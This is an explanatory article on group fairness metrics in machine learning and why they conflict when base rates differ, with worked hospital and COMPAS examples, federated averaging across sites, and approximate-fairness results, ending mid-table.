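# Group fairness metrics and model accuracy when data differ across groups and sites

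## Groups, base rates, fairness metrics and federated training

Group fairness in machine learning concerns whether a model's decisions and mistakes are spread evenly across groups of people, such as women and men. Researchers have proposed dozens of metrics for it, which compare some rate across the groups. In federated learning, hospitals, banks or phones train one model together while each keeps its own records. Both subjects are relevant when institutions with different populations share a model that affects how people are treated.

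*Federated Learning of Electronic Health Records to Improve Mortality Prediction* (Vaid, Jaladanki and colleagues, 2021) used the records of 4,029 patients admitted to five Mount Sinai hospitals in New York City early in the COVID-19 pandemic to predict who would die within seven days. In the federated version, the hospitals exchanged model parameters but no patient data. Their patients differed considerably. In Brooklyn, 53% were Black and 24% died within seven days, compared with 12% and 23% in Queens and 22% and 6% at Mount Sinai West.

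Suppose the hospitals used such a model to decide who gets a closely monitored bed, and wanted the decision to be fair to Black and white patients. They would need to know which fairness metrics the model could satisfy together, and whether enforcing one of them would make its predictions less accurate. Neither question has a simple answer at a single hospital, and both are harder to answer across five hospitals with different patients.

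### Rates and metrics

The characteristic that defines the groups, here race, is called the sensitive attribute. Deleting it from the data is a poor way to make a model fair. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, explains that many ordinary features correlate slightly with race or sex, and that a model with enough of them can in effect reconstruct the missing column. Deletion also prevents anyone from checking how the groups fare.

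This example uses two invented groups of 1,000 patients each. The model either flags a patient as high-risk (a positive decision) or does not. The patient then either dies (the positive outcome) or survives. A confusion matrix gives the number of patients in each of the four combinations.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Died, flagged (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Died, not flagged (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
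| Survived, flagged (false positives) | 80 | 90 |
| Survived, not flagged (true negatives) | 720 | 810 |

Every rate that matters here is a ratio of these counts.

| Rate | How to compute it | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, *p* | All who died ÷ everyone | 20% | 10% |
| Selection rate | All flagged ÷ everyone | 24% | 17% |
| True positive rate | Flagged deaths ÷ all deaths | 80% | 80% |
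| False positive rate | Flagged survivors ÷ all survivors | 10% | 10% |
| Positive predictive value | Flagged deaths ÷ all flagged | 67% | 47% |
| Accuracy | Correct decisions ÷ everyone | 88% | 89% |

A "positive" outcome can be good or bad. In this example it means death, in criminal justice studies it usually means reoffending, and in lending studies it can mean either repaying a loan or defaulting on one. A false positive can therefore lead to a loan for someone who will default or jail for someone who would not have reoffended, so it helps to check which outcome a study labels positive.

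Demographic parity requires equal selection rates across groups. It guards against a model that excludes one group, even when the recorded outcomes seem to justify doing so. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions but difficult to justify for predicting reoffending. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a firm could satisfy it by selecting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other at the same rate. The metric also rules out a perfect predictor whenever base rates differ. For example, a model that flagged exactly the patients who were going to die would fail if it flagged 20% of group A and 10% of group B.

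Hardt and colleagues proposed two alternatives that a perfect predictor always passes. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate in each group, so that the model doesn't miss people who are truly positive more often in one group than in another. Equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, which protects against false alarms that fall mostly on one group. The invented model satisfies both exactly.

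The main weakness of these two metrics is that they rely on the recorded outcome. Death within seven days is about as reliable a label as medicine has. Reoffending is a much less reliable label because it is usually measured by new arrests, and police do not arrest everyone who offends. When the label reflects unequal treatment, equal error rates measured against it are weak evidence of fairness.

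Predictive parity requires that a positive decision be correct equally often in each group, which means equal positive predictive values. The invented model does badly on this metric because two in three flagged patients in group A die, compared with fewer than half in group B. A doctor who noticed this would start to give the flag less weight for patients in group B.

Calibration within groups applies to a model's scores, before they are turned into yes-or-no decisions. In every group, a share *s* of the people given score *s* must have the positive outcome. If the model predicts death, calibration means that 30% of the women with a score of 0.3 die, as do 30% of the men with that score. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) explain in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that if the same score carries different risks in different groups, whoever uses the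 scores has a reason to treat people with equal scores differently by group.

Chouldechova uses a slightly looser version, in which each score must correspond to the same risk in both groups but need not equal that risk. Replacing each score with the risk it corresponds to turns this version into the stricter one.

Calibrated scores can still fail predictive parity. Suppose a hospital flags every patient who scores above 0.5. If most flagged patients score around 0.9 in one group and around 0.6 in the other, the flag will be correct far more often in the first group, even though the scores are calibrated in both.

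Two organisations reached different conclusions about COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, because they used different metrics. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black defendants because its error rates differed by race. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova confirmed both observations from the same data. Both can hold because the metrics conflict when base rates differ.

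Models rarely satisfy a metric exactly, so researchers report a fairness gap, which is the difference between the groups in whichever rate the metric compares. The invented model has a demographic parity gap of 7 percentage points and a predictive parity gap of about 20. Some studies report a ratio instead, which can give a different impression. A gap of 7 points sounds modest, but group B's selection rate is only 71% of group A's, below the 80% threshold that some writers borrow from American discrimination law. With more than two groups, researchers can also use other measures, such as the standard deviation across groups. Two studies that both report "the gap" may therefore have measured different things.

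### How federated averaging works

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines federated learning as a setting in which several clients solve a machine learning problem together under a central server, while each client's raw data stay where they are. A client is a single data holder, such as a phone, a bank or a hospital. A federation of phones may have millions of members, while one of banks or hospitals typically has between 2 and 100. Most questions about group fairness arise in these smaller federations.

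McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the standard method, federated averaging (FedAvg), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. One round goes as follows.

1. The server sends the current model parameters, *w*, to the participating clients. With phones these are a random sample. With hospitals it is often everybody.
2. Each client *k* starts from *w* and trains on its own records. It takes a small batch, works out how to change each parameter so as to reduce the prediction error on that batch, makes a small change in that direction, and moves on to the next batch. It may go through all its records several times.
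3. Each client returns its new parameters, *w*ₖ, to the server. The records stay behind.
4. The server averages what it receives, weighting each client by its share of the records: new *w* = Σ (*n*ₖ/*n*) *w*ₖ, where *n*ₖ is the number of records at client *k* and *n* is the total.

The server then sends out the new *w*, and the cycle repeats until the model stops improving.

McMahan and colleagues averaged two neural networks for recognising handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 images. The average performed badly when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a much lower error on the full training set than either network alone. This is why all clients begin every round of federated training with the same model.

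The weights in step 4 affect fairness. Weighted by patient numbers, Mount Sinai Hospital would contribute 41% of the average in the New York federation and Brooklyn 15%, even though Brooklyn had more deaths (148 against 118) and a far larger share of Black patients. FedAvg is designed to minimise the average error over all records and does not take groups into account. If the clients with the most data don't represent the wider population, the shared model is skewed towards their data.

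The server also never receives anyone's race or outcome, so it cannot rebalance the data or compute a fairness gap by itself. Clients can, however, send it summary counts. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (Salazar, Araujo and colleagues, 2024) lists this restriction among the main reasons methods designed for a single dataset cannot be applied directly to federated training.

### How clients differ

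Data heterogeneity means differences between clients' data, or between the training data and data from the people the model is later used on. Four kinds matter for group fairness.

Clients can have different mixes of groups. *Enhancing segmentation fairness through curriculum learning and progressive loss*, a study of hip and knee X-rays, split its images by the medical centre that took them. In the hip data, 157 of 213 people at one site were Black, against 5 of 129 at another. Any racial gap measured at the second site would depend on only five Black people, so one changed prediction could move it by 20 percentage points.

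Clients can differ in base rates, as the New York hospitals did, with seven-day mortality ranging from 5.6% to 24.2%. The fairness metrics depend on the base rate of each group at each client. Two hospitals with the same overall mortality may have opposite mortality patterns by race.

Feature distributions can differ too. *A Comprehensive Survey of Federated Transfer Learning* (2024) gives the example of two hospitals that both predict diabetes, but one hospital's patients have a higher average body mass index. The link between body mass index and diabetes may still be identical at both.

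Finally, the label may mean different things. Lenders, for example, have to choose how late a payment must be to count as a default, and whether a partly recovered debt counts. According to *Classification*, the recorded outcome in one large American dataset on credit scores covers anyone who fell 90 days behind on at least one account or acquired a new collection account or public record item. A bank that counted only written-off loans would give many of the same borrowers the opposite label.

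This last kind is the hardest for a shared model to handle. Avent and colleagues observe that clients still face the same prediction problem when only the features differ, so one model may work for all of them. But if identical people receive different labels at different clients, no single model can be right everywhere, and some tailoring to each client may be essential.

Real federations mix these kinds of differences, which can be hard to tell apart. Brooklyn's patients had a median age of 72.5, compared with 63.3 at Mount Sinai Hospital, so age, a difference in features, may explain some of Brooklyn's higher mortality. But age cannot fully explain the differences in mortality between hospitals, because patients at Mount Sinai West were older than those at Mount Sinai Hospital and died less often.

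Some researchers create heterogeneity artificially. When Avent and colleagues surveyed the field, most such experiments focused on differences in how common each label was, produced by dividing an existing dataset according to its labels. A method that handles those differences has not necessarily been tested on other kinds of heterogeneity.

### Fair to groups, or fair to clients

Global fairness is a fairness metric computed over the pooled population of all clients, and local fairness is the same metric computed separately at each client. A model can pass one test while failing the other, so with several clients, one has to say where the gap is measured.

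Both of these are forms of group fairness, but much of the federated literature uses "fairness" to mean something else, usually client fairness, which requires the model to be about equally accurate at every client. A loan model that works well for large banks and poorly for small ones violates it. q-FFL, a well-known method for client fairness, gives more weight in training to the clients where the model currently has the largest errors. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (Mukhtiar, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) lists several other meanings, including rewards in proportion to what a client contributes and similar waiting times for payment across clients.

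A minority of papers on fairness in federated learning address group fairness. Salazar and colleagues searched for works on federated learning up to March 2025 with words like "fair" or "bias" in the title. They found 216 articles, 48 of which dealt specifically with group fairness. In medicine, the review *Federated Learning in Healthcare Ethics* found that 19 of its 38 studies addressed fairness between institutions.

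Client fairness is easy to confuse with group fairness because both sound like matters of equity. Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho (2025), in *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction*, trained models across 21 Brazilian hospitals with 17,022 patients and described federated learning as "an equity-enabling mechanism". They meant that hospitals with little data gained the most. They measured the gain in AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died has a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor. At the smallest hospital, with 86 patients, one federated model raised the AUC by 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.63). At most of the hospitals, the interval for the gain included zero. These results compare hospitals, so they don't show whether the models missed more deaths among women than among men.

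A model could be 88% accurate at all 21 hospitals and still miss twice as many dying women as dying men at each. It could also have equal error rates for women and men at every hospital but make much worse predictions for everybody at the small ones. Researchers therefore have to check differences between hospitals and differences between patient groups separately. *Federated Learning for Predicting Major Postoperative Complications*, a study of two hospital centres in Florida, broke its results down by patient group. At both centres, performance differed significantly between female and male patients for sepsis, cardiovascular complications and blood clots in the veins. A centrally trained model showed similar patterns, so federation was probably not the main cause.

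### Where mitigation can act

An institution that finds a gap can intervene in the data, in the training or in the decisions.

Changing the data (pre-processing) might mean sampling more records from an under-represented group, correcting suspect labels, or transforming the features so that they reveal less about the sensitive attribute. Changing the training (in-processing) usually means adding a constraint or penalty so that training limits the fairness gap as well as prediction errors. Another version trains a second model to infer the sensitive attribute from the first model's predictions, and adjusts the first model until the second can no longer do so.

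Post-processing changes the decisions without changing the trained model. The simplest way is to set a different score threshold for each group, for example so that the true positive rates match.

*Classification* compares what these options demand. Intervening in training can preserve the most accuracy, because the fairness criterion is part of the optimisation, but it requires access to the raw data and the training code. Adjusting thresholds works even for a model bought from someone else, but two people with the same score can then receive different decisions explicitly because of their group, which many people object to. In a federation, the server can make the adjustment once for everyone, each client can make it for its own population, or they can divide the work.

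## Why fairness metrics conflict when base rates differ

If groups have different base rates, an imperfect model cannot satisfy every fairness metric at once, whether an institution changes the data, the training or the decisions. This limit follows from arithmetic, so it applies to any set of imperfect yes-or-no decisions, including those made by judges and doctors.

### An identity that links the rates

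The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive people whom the model misses, or 1 minus the true positive rate (TPR). Chouldechova showed that in any group one identity connects it with the false positive rate (FPR), the positive predictive value (PPV) and the base rate *p*:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

We can derive the false positive rate by counting. In a group of *N* people, *Np* are truly positive, and the model flags a share 1 − FNR of them, which gives *Np*(1 − FNR) true positives. A share PPV of all flags is correct and a share 1 − PPV is wrong, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for every true positive. Multiplying this ratio by the number of true positives gives the number of false positives. Dividing that by *N*(1 − *p*), the number of truly negative people, cancels *N* and gives FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

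In this example, a model has a PPV of 80% and an FNR of 20% in each of two groups of 1,000 people. The base rate is 50% in group H and 30% in group L. In group H, the model flags 400 of the 500 truly positive people. Because only 80% of its flags are correct, it must also flag 100 of the 500 truly negative people, for a false positive rate of 20%. In group L, it flags 240 of the 300 truly positive people and 60 of the 700 truly negative people, for a false positive rate of 8.6%. With these base rates, equalizing the false positive rates requires changing the PPV or the FNR in at least one group.

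Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, proves the identity with Bayes' rule. Written as odds, it becomes:

PPV/(1 − PPV) = *p*/(1 − *p*) × TPR/FPR

The left side is the odds that a flagged person is truly positive. The right side is the odds before seeing the flag, multiplied by the strength of the flag as evidence. Equalized odds makes that evidence equally strong in both groups, so groups that start from different odds also end at different odds. In the hospital example with base rates of 20% and 10%, a flag multiplied the odds of death by 8 in each group (80% ÷ 10%). The odds rose from 1:4 to 2:1 in group A and from 1:9 to 8:9 in group B, which correspond to the predictive values of 67% and 47% in the table.

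People often overlook the starting odds. Liang gives the example of a medical test that detects 95% of people with a condition and wrongly flags 5% of those without it. A positive result multiplies the odds of having the condition by 19, but if only 1% of people have it, someone who tests positive is still probably healthy.

Berk, Heidari and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments*, isolate the effect of the base rate with invented figures for people on parole. Of 1,000 women, half fail, and the algorithm makes the wrong prediction for 40% of those who fail and 40% of those who succeed. For men, they double the number who fail to 1,000 and keep the number who succeed at 500. The error rates are still 40%, so equalized odds holds. But a prediction of failure is wrong 25% of the time for men and 40% for women, while a prediction of success is wrong 57% of the time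 for men and 40% for women.

Berk and colleagues then adjust the men's predictions until a prediction of success is equally reliable for both sexes. This lowers the men's false negative rate to 20% while the women's stays at 40%, so the model no longer satisfies equalized odds. It also raises the share of men predicted to fail from 53% to 67%, compared with 50% of women, which moves the model further from demographic parity.

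*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) notes that the identity allows equal error rates and equal predictive values, even when base rates differ, if the model has no false positives or no true positives. A model without false positives need not be perfect. It could flag only the clearest cases and miss 40% of the truly positive people in each group, and its flags would always be correct, whatever the base rates.

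### When the model knows everyone's true risk

It is tempting to blame these gaps on a bad model or on biased data. A simple example shows that neither is necessary.

Suppose groups H and L are the same size, and everyone has some true probability of the positive outcome. In group H these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in group L between 0 and 0.6. The base rates are the averages of these probabilities, 50% and 30% as before. Each person's score from the model equals their true probability, so the scores are calibrated within both groups. The institution flags everyone with a score above 0.5.

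In group H, half the people pass the cut-off. Their probabilities average 0.75, so 37.5% of the group are true positives, out of the 50% who are actually positive. In group L, only the one in six people with probabilities between 0.5 and 0.6 pass. Their probabilities average 0.55, so about 9% of the group are true positives, out of the 30% who are actually positive.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
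| Base rate | 50% | 30% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 17% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 11% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 55% |

The decisions fail demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds and predictive parity, even though the model does not use group membership and people with the same risk always get the same decision. The true positive rate is low in group L because most of the people in it who turned out positive had probabilities below 0.5. Nothing known beforehand distinguished them from people with the same probability who turned out negative.

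The direction of the gaps is typical. *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) finds that when predictions are uncertain, groups with higher average outcomes usually have higher false positive rates and lower false negative rates than groups with lower average outcomes. Omitting demographic variables from the data doesn't correct this, and the example has none to omit.

If the positive outcome is repaying a loan, people who would repay are refused far more often in group L than in group H. If it is reoffending, people who would not reoffend are detained more often in group H than in group L.

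### Why each pair of metrics conflicts

The identity concerns yes-or-no decisions, so the metrics need slightly broader definitions to cover scores too. A score satisfies demographic parity if its distribution is the same in both groups. It satisfies equalized odds if its distribution is the same in both groups among truly positive people, and also among truly negative people. It satisfies sufficiency, the looser version of calibration described earlier, if people with the same score have the same risk in both groups.

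Matsui Smola and Smola prove that any two of these metrics conflict when base rates differ. Their proofs use the law of total expectation, by which a group's average equals the average of its subgroups' averages, weighted by subgroup size. Here the subgroups are the people who are truly positive and those who are truly negative.

Demographic parity and equalized odds can hold together only if the model has no predictive signal. A group's selection rate is *p* × TPR + (1 − *p*) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one selection rate from the other leaves:

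gap in selection rates = (*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ) × (TPR − FPR)

where *p*ₕ and *p*ₗ are the base rates of groups H and L. Demographic parity requires this gap to be zero. The base rates differ, so TPR must equal FPR, and the model flags truly positive people no more often than anyone else. A coin toss would do as well. For scores, the same argument applies at every possible cut-off.

The formula also gives the size of the gap in a useful model. In the hospital example, the base rates differ by 10 percentage points and the TPR exceeds the FPR by 70, so the demographic parity gap was 10% × 70%, or 7 percentage points.

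This matters for pre-processing methods that transform the features to hide the sensitive attribute, so that any model built on the new features will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola show that features that guarantee both demographic parity and equalized odds can't help predict the outcome. These methods therefore have to give up some of one metric or the other if their features are to be useful for prediction.

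Equalized odds and sufficiency can hold together only if prediction is perfect. To see why, replace each score with the risk it corresponds to, so that the scores are calibrated. A group's average score then equals its base rate. Let *y* be the average score of truly positive people and *x* that of truly negative people. Equalized odds makes *x* and *y* the same in both groups, so:

*p*ₕ = *p*ₕ*y* + (1 − *p*ₕ)*x*

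*p*ₗ = *p*ₗ*y* + (1 − *p*ₗ)*x*

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *p*ₕ − *p*ₗ = (*p*ₕ − *p*ₗ)(*y* − *x*), so *y* − *x* = 1. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, *y* must be 1 and *x* must be 0. Every truly positive person therefore has a score of 1, and everyone else has 0.

Demographic parity and sufficiency can never both hold when base rates differ. After the same replacement, sufficiency makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, while demographic parity makes the two averages equal. Even a perfect predictor violates demographic parity, and a model that gives everyone the same score violates sufficiency, because that score corresponds to a 50% risk in group H and a 30% risk in group L.

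Matsui Smola and Smola also prove a more general result. Whenever the groups' features have different distributions, a model can pass every metric on a finite checklist and still fail some other metric, even if the base rates are equal. Passing a checklist therefore doesn't prove that a model is fair. This result is less worrying in practice than the pairwise conflicts, because the theorem's definition of a metric includes a very wide range of comparisons between the groups, and the one the model fails could be one nobody cares about.

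### The theorem for risk scores

The best-known result on these conflicts is the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, which uses weaker conditions than equalized odds. It starts from people with recorded features, where a certain share of the people with each combination of features are truly positive. A risk assignment sorts people into bins according to their features, possibly with some randomness, and gives each bin a score. The theorem concerns these conditions:

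- Calibration within groups: in each group, the expected share of truly positive people in a bin equals the bin's score.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive people have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the negative class: truly negative people have the same average score in both groups.

If a risk assignment satisfies all of these fairness conditions, either the features allow perfect prediction or the two groups have equal base rates. Perfect prediction means that for every combination of features, either everyone with that combination is truly positive or nobody is.

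The balance conditions compare only averages, whereas equalized odds requires whole distributions to match. The proof for equalized odds and sufficiency also works for the balance conditions, because it uses only the averages *x* and *y*. In Kleinberg and colleagues' geometric description, the equation *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* is a straight line for each group on a graph of *x* and *y*. The two groups' lines coincide if their base rates are equal; otherwise they cross only at *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which is perfect prediction.

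The perfectly informed score from the example satisfies calibration but fails both balance conditions. The average score for truly positive people is 0.67 in group H and 0.40 in group L. For truly negative people, it is 0.33 in group H and 0.26 in group L.

When base rates are equal, the conditions can all hold, but a given score may still violate them. Kleinberg and colleagues show that the conditions are compatible by giving everyone the same score, the shared base rate, which can't distinguish between people. For example, group H has the same base rate as a group in which everyone's true probability is exactly 0.5. The true probabilities are calibrated scores in both groups, yet truly positive people average 0.67 in group H and 0.50 in the other group, because the features reveal more about group H.

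The conflict remains even if the model uses the sensitive attribute or learns the risks more accurately, because the theorem allows the features to include group membership and already assumes that the risk for each combination of features is known exactly. Relaxing calibration a little doesn't help much either. Matsui Smola and Smola note that the proof still holds if the average score misses the base rate by the same amount in both groups. All the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

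### Pairs that can hold together

Weaker metrics are easier to satisfy together because each constrains less of the confusion matrix. A group's base rate and two other rates are normally enough to determine all four cells. An institution can therefore choose two rates to equalise across groups, but the others will then depend on the base rate and usually differ.

The following table gives examples for base rates of 50% and 30%. Each cell shows the rate for group H and then for group L.

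| What is equal | Selection rate | True positive rate | False positive rate | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity and equal false negative rates | 50% / 30% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 8.6% | 80% / 80% |
| Predictive parity and equal false positive rates | 21% / 30% | 34% / 80% | 8.6% / 8.6% | 80% / 80% |
| Equalized odds | 50% / 38% | 80% / 80% | 20% / 20% | 80% / 63% |
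| Demographic parity and equal opportunity | 50% / 50% | 75% / 75% | 25% / 39% | 75% / 45% |
| Demographic parity and predictive parity | 25% / 25% | 40% / 67% | 10% / 7.1% | 80% / 80% |

These combinations are arithmetically possible. Whether a real model can reach one of them depends on how well it predicts the outcome in each group.

With the perfectly informed score, the institution can achieve both demographic parity and equal opportunity by lowering group L's cut-off from 0.5 to 0.3. It then flags half of each group and catches 75% of the truly positive people in each. However, the false positive rate in group L rises from 11% to 39% while group H's stays at 25%, so false alarms become more frequent in group L than in group H. The gap in predictive values also widens, because only 45% of flags in group L are now correct.

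A model can have both predictive parity and equal false positive rates, but here it would miss many more of group H's truly positive people. Lowering that group's false positive rate to 8.6% at the same PPV raises the share of truly positive people the model misses from 20% to 66%. Raising group L's false positive rate to 20% instead is impossible, because with a PPV of 80% that rate can't exceed 10.7%, even if the model catches every truly positive person in the group.

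The last row of the table satisfies demographic parity and predictive parity but not sufficiency, which can't hold alongside demographic parity when base rates differ. Predictive parity is weaker than sufficiency because it only covers the people the model flags. Among those it does not flag, 40% are truly positive in group H and 13% in group L, so a negative decision is much less reliable in group H.

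When base rates differ, predictive parity and equalized odds conflict, so at least one of the false negative rate, the false positive rate and the predictive value must differ between groups. Chouldechova suggests that in at least some cases it may be best to let the predictive values differ, which an institution can do by using a different cut-off for each group.

### COMPAS

The dispute over COMPAS shows the conflict in real data. COMPAS gives defendants a risk score from 1 to 10. ProPublica took the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014 and checked whether they reoffended within two years. It treated scores above 4 as higher-risk. Chouldechova analysed the records of the 3,696 Black and 2,454 white defendants in these data.

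| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica found that among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher risk. Among people who did reoffend, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to be labeled lower risk.

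Northpointe, since renamed equivant, based its reply on predictive values, which are close but not identical. In its *Response to ProPublica*, the company rejects the conclusion of racial bias and objects that ProPublica relied on statistics that "did not take into account the different base rates".

With base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool that satisfies predictive parity must have unequal error rates unless it makes no false alarms. Chouldechova calls the gaps in COMPAS's error rates a direct consequence of this. So the gaps alone are not evidence that Northpointe designed COMPAS badly or that the tool treats Black defendants differently from others with the same risk.

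However, the arithmetic explains only why there had to be a gap, not why it was this large. If the PPV had been 59% and the false negative rate 48% for both races, then by Chouldechova's identity the false positive rate would have been about 38% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. The gap would have been 15 percentage points instead of 21. Predictive parity also doesn't rule out bias, since it leaves out everyone labeled lower-risk and doesn't measure whether the tool uses the available information well.

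Northpointe could have removed the false positive gap while keeping predictive parity, but only with many more false negatives among Black defendants. Chouldechova calculates that, at a PPV of 59.1% for both races, matching the false positive rates would raise the false negative rate for Black defendants to around 70%.

Two other explanations for the gap are incomplete. Some critics argued that ProPublica's cut-off of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found considerable gaps at 7 as well. Differences in criminal history explain only part of the gap. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.72 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, number of prior offences and severity of the charge.

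The gaps in error rates lead to unequal sentences when a higher-risk label brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives high-risk defendants the maximum sentence and everyone else the minimum. Among people who don't reoffend, the average sentences for the two races then differ by the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If a higher-risk label added 12 months, Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about 2.6 months more on average than white defendants who would not. Among people who would reoffend, Black defendants would serve about 2.4 months more, and both differences can occur even when predictive parity holds.

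*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had mistakenly included too many reoffenders in its dataset. Correcting this lowers the overall two-year reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rate is calculated only among people who did not reoffend, and the false negative rate only among those who did, so both barely change. Predictive values do change, because they are calculated from reoffenders and non-reoffenders together. If the correction reduced the odds of reoffending by the same factor for both races, the predictive values would fall from 63% and 59% to roughly 54% and 50%. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds, and the conflict remains as long as the corrected base rates differ.

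Arrests are a weak label for reoffending. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so some people counted as false positives probably reoffended without being caught. If police catch Black and white offenders at different rates, the 12-point difference in base rates partly reflects policing, which also affects every rate in the table. The metrics would still conflict on the recorded data, but some of the conflict would come from how the label was produced.

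### The same conflict in educational and employment tests

Work on this problem predates 2016. Matsui Smola and Smola recount that researchers in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests, and showed that these could not all hold at the same time. The main papers include those by Darlington and Thorndike in 1971, Cole in 1973, and Petersen and Novick in 1976.

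Their definitions are close to the current ones. Robert Thorndike wanted each group's selection rate to be proportional to the share of the group who would succeed. Nancy Cole wanted applicants who would succeed to have the same chance of selection in every group, which is now called equal opportunity. Calibration became a widely accepted standard in testing, where researchers call a test that satisfies it free from predictive bias. An early version of Chouldechova's paper presented the COMPAS result in this older language, as a connection between the psychometric idea of a fair test and error rates.

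These researchers would also have disagreed about the perfectly informed score. Suppose the positive outcome is success in a job and a flag is a job offer. The score is free from predictive bias, but by Thorndike's standard it is unfair to group L, where 30% would succeed but only 17% get an offer, while in group H both figures are 50%. It is also unfair to group L by Cole's standard, because applicants who would succeed have a 31% chance of an offer in group L and a 75% chance in group H. Lowering group L's cut-off to 0.3 would satisfy Cole's standard, but 50% of the group would then get an offer when only 30% would succeed, which is unfair to group H by Thorndike's standard.

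## Approximate fairness and the choice between conflicting metrics

The impossibility theorems rule out exact equality, but few institutions need it. A hospital might accept true positive rates of 80% in one group and 78% in another. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) investigated how often several metrics can be satisfied at the same time if small gaps count as fair.

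### Allowing small gaps

Suppose groups H and L again have base rates of 50% and 30%, and gaps of up to 5 percentage points are allowed. A model catches 80% of truly positive people in both groups, with a false positive rate of 10% in group H and 5% in group L. Its positive predictive values are then 89% and 87%, so all three gaps are within the tolerance. Because group L's false positive rate is half of group H's, a flag is twice as strong as evidence in group L, which nearly makes up for the group's lower starting odds.

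The same tolerance narrows the gap in predictive value much less for a weaker model. If the model correctly flags 60% of positive people in both groups, with false positive rates of 30% and 25%, the predictive values are 67% and 51%. Lowering the false positive rate from 30% to 25% raises the likelihood ratio of a flag by only a fifth, from 2 to 2.4.

Bell and colleagues used a program that lists every solution to a set of equations to find the combinations of false positive rates, false negative rates and predictive values that two groups could have. They allowed only whole percentages for each rate. With no tolerance, they found 3,640 combinations, all with equal base rates. With a tolerance of 10 points, they found 199,314. At 5 points, there were many solutions when the base rates differed by less than 20 points, especially when both were near 50%. However, a model trained on real data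 may not be able to achieve any of these combinations.

If accuracy replaces the predictive value, there is a formula. When two groups have the same error rates, their accuracies differ by the base-rate gap multiplied by the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. With a tolerance of γ on all three metrics, those two error rates can therefore differ by up to 2γ/Δ, where Δ is the base-rate gap. The share of all possible pairs of error rates that meet this condition is:

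share = 4γ/Δ − 4γ²/Δ²

With a tolerance of 5 points, the share of pairs that qualify is 75% for a base-rate gap of 20 points and 44% for a gap of 40. These shares are less encouraging than they look, because half of the qualifying pairs belong to models that do worse than random guessing. Equal accuracy is easier to combine with equal error rates than predictive parity is. If a model has the same error rates in both groups, and its false positive rate equals its false negative rate, then its accuracy is the same in both groups whatever the base rates.

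Bell and colleagues also used five real datasets, with 32 combinations of outcome and sensitive attribute. For each combination, they searched for a list of people to select in which 30% would be selected wrongly and each group's error rates and predictive value would be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. They found such a list for all but three combinations.

Under a tolerance based on ratios, the relative difference between base rates matters more than the gap in percentage points, which doesn't predict the failures well. For one outcome of a Ukrainian school exam, the base rates were 4% for girls and 11% for boys, and no list worked. For commuting times in New York, the base rates of racial groups ranged from 49% to 69%, a gap about three times as large, but lists of 5% to 55% of the population worked.

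There are two reasons to discount these results. The search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it shows that a fair list exists, but not that a model could find it. Short lists can also pass too easily. In a diabetes dataset where 90% of women and 45% of men were truly positive, only lists of 5% to 10% of patients passed. Lists this short miss most truly positive people of both sexes, which makes the false negative rates look similar. But Chouldechova's identity implies that truly positive men must then be at least about three times as likely as truly positive women to be on the list, which few people would call equal if the list decides who gets treatment.

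### Calibrated scores and equal errors in decisions

Calibration conflicts with equal error rates when both apply to the same output. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, instead require the scores to be calibrated within each group and the yes-or-no decisions to have equal error rates across groups, with the same cut-off for everyone.

They prove that this works for a given set of decisions if, in each group, the share of flagged people who are truly positive is at least the cut-off and the share of unflagged people who are truly positive is below it. They construct the scores by giving each person the average risk of the people in their group who receive the same decision. These scores are calibrated, and the cut-off falls between each group's two scores.

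For a cut-off of 0.5, the following scores work for groups H and L.

| | Group H | Group L |
|---|---|---|
| Score of flagged people | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Score of everyone else | 0.38 | 0.21 |
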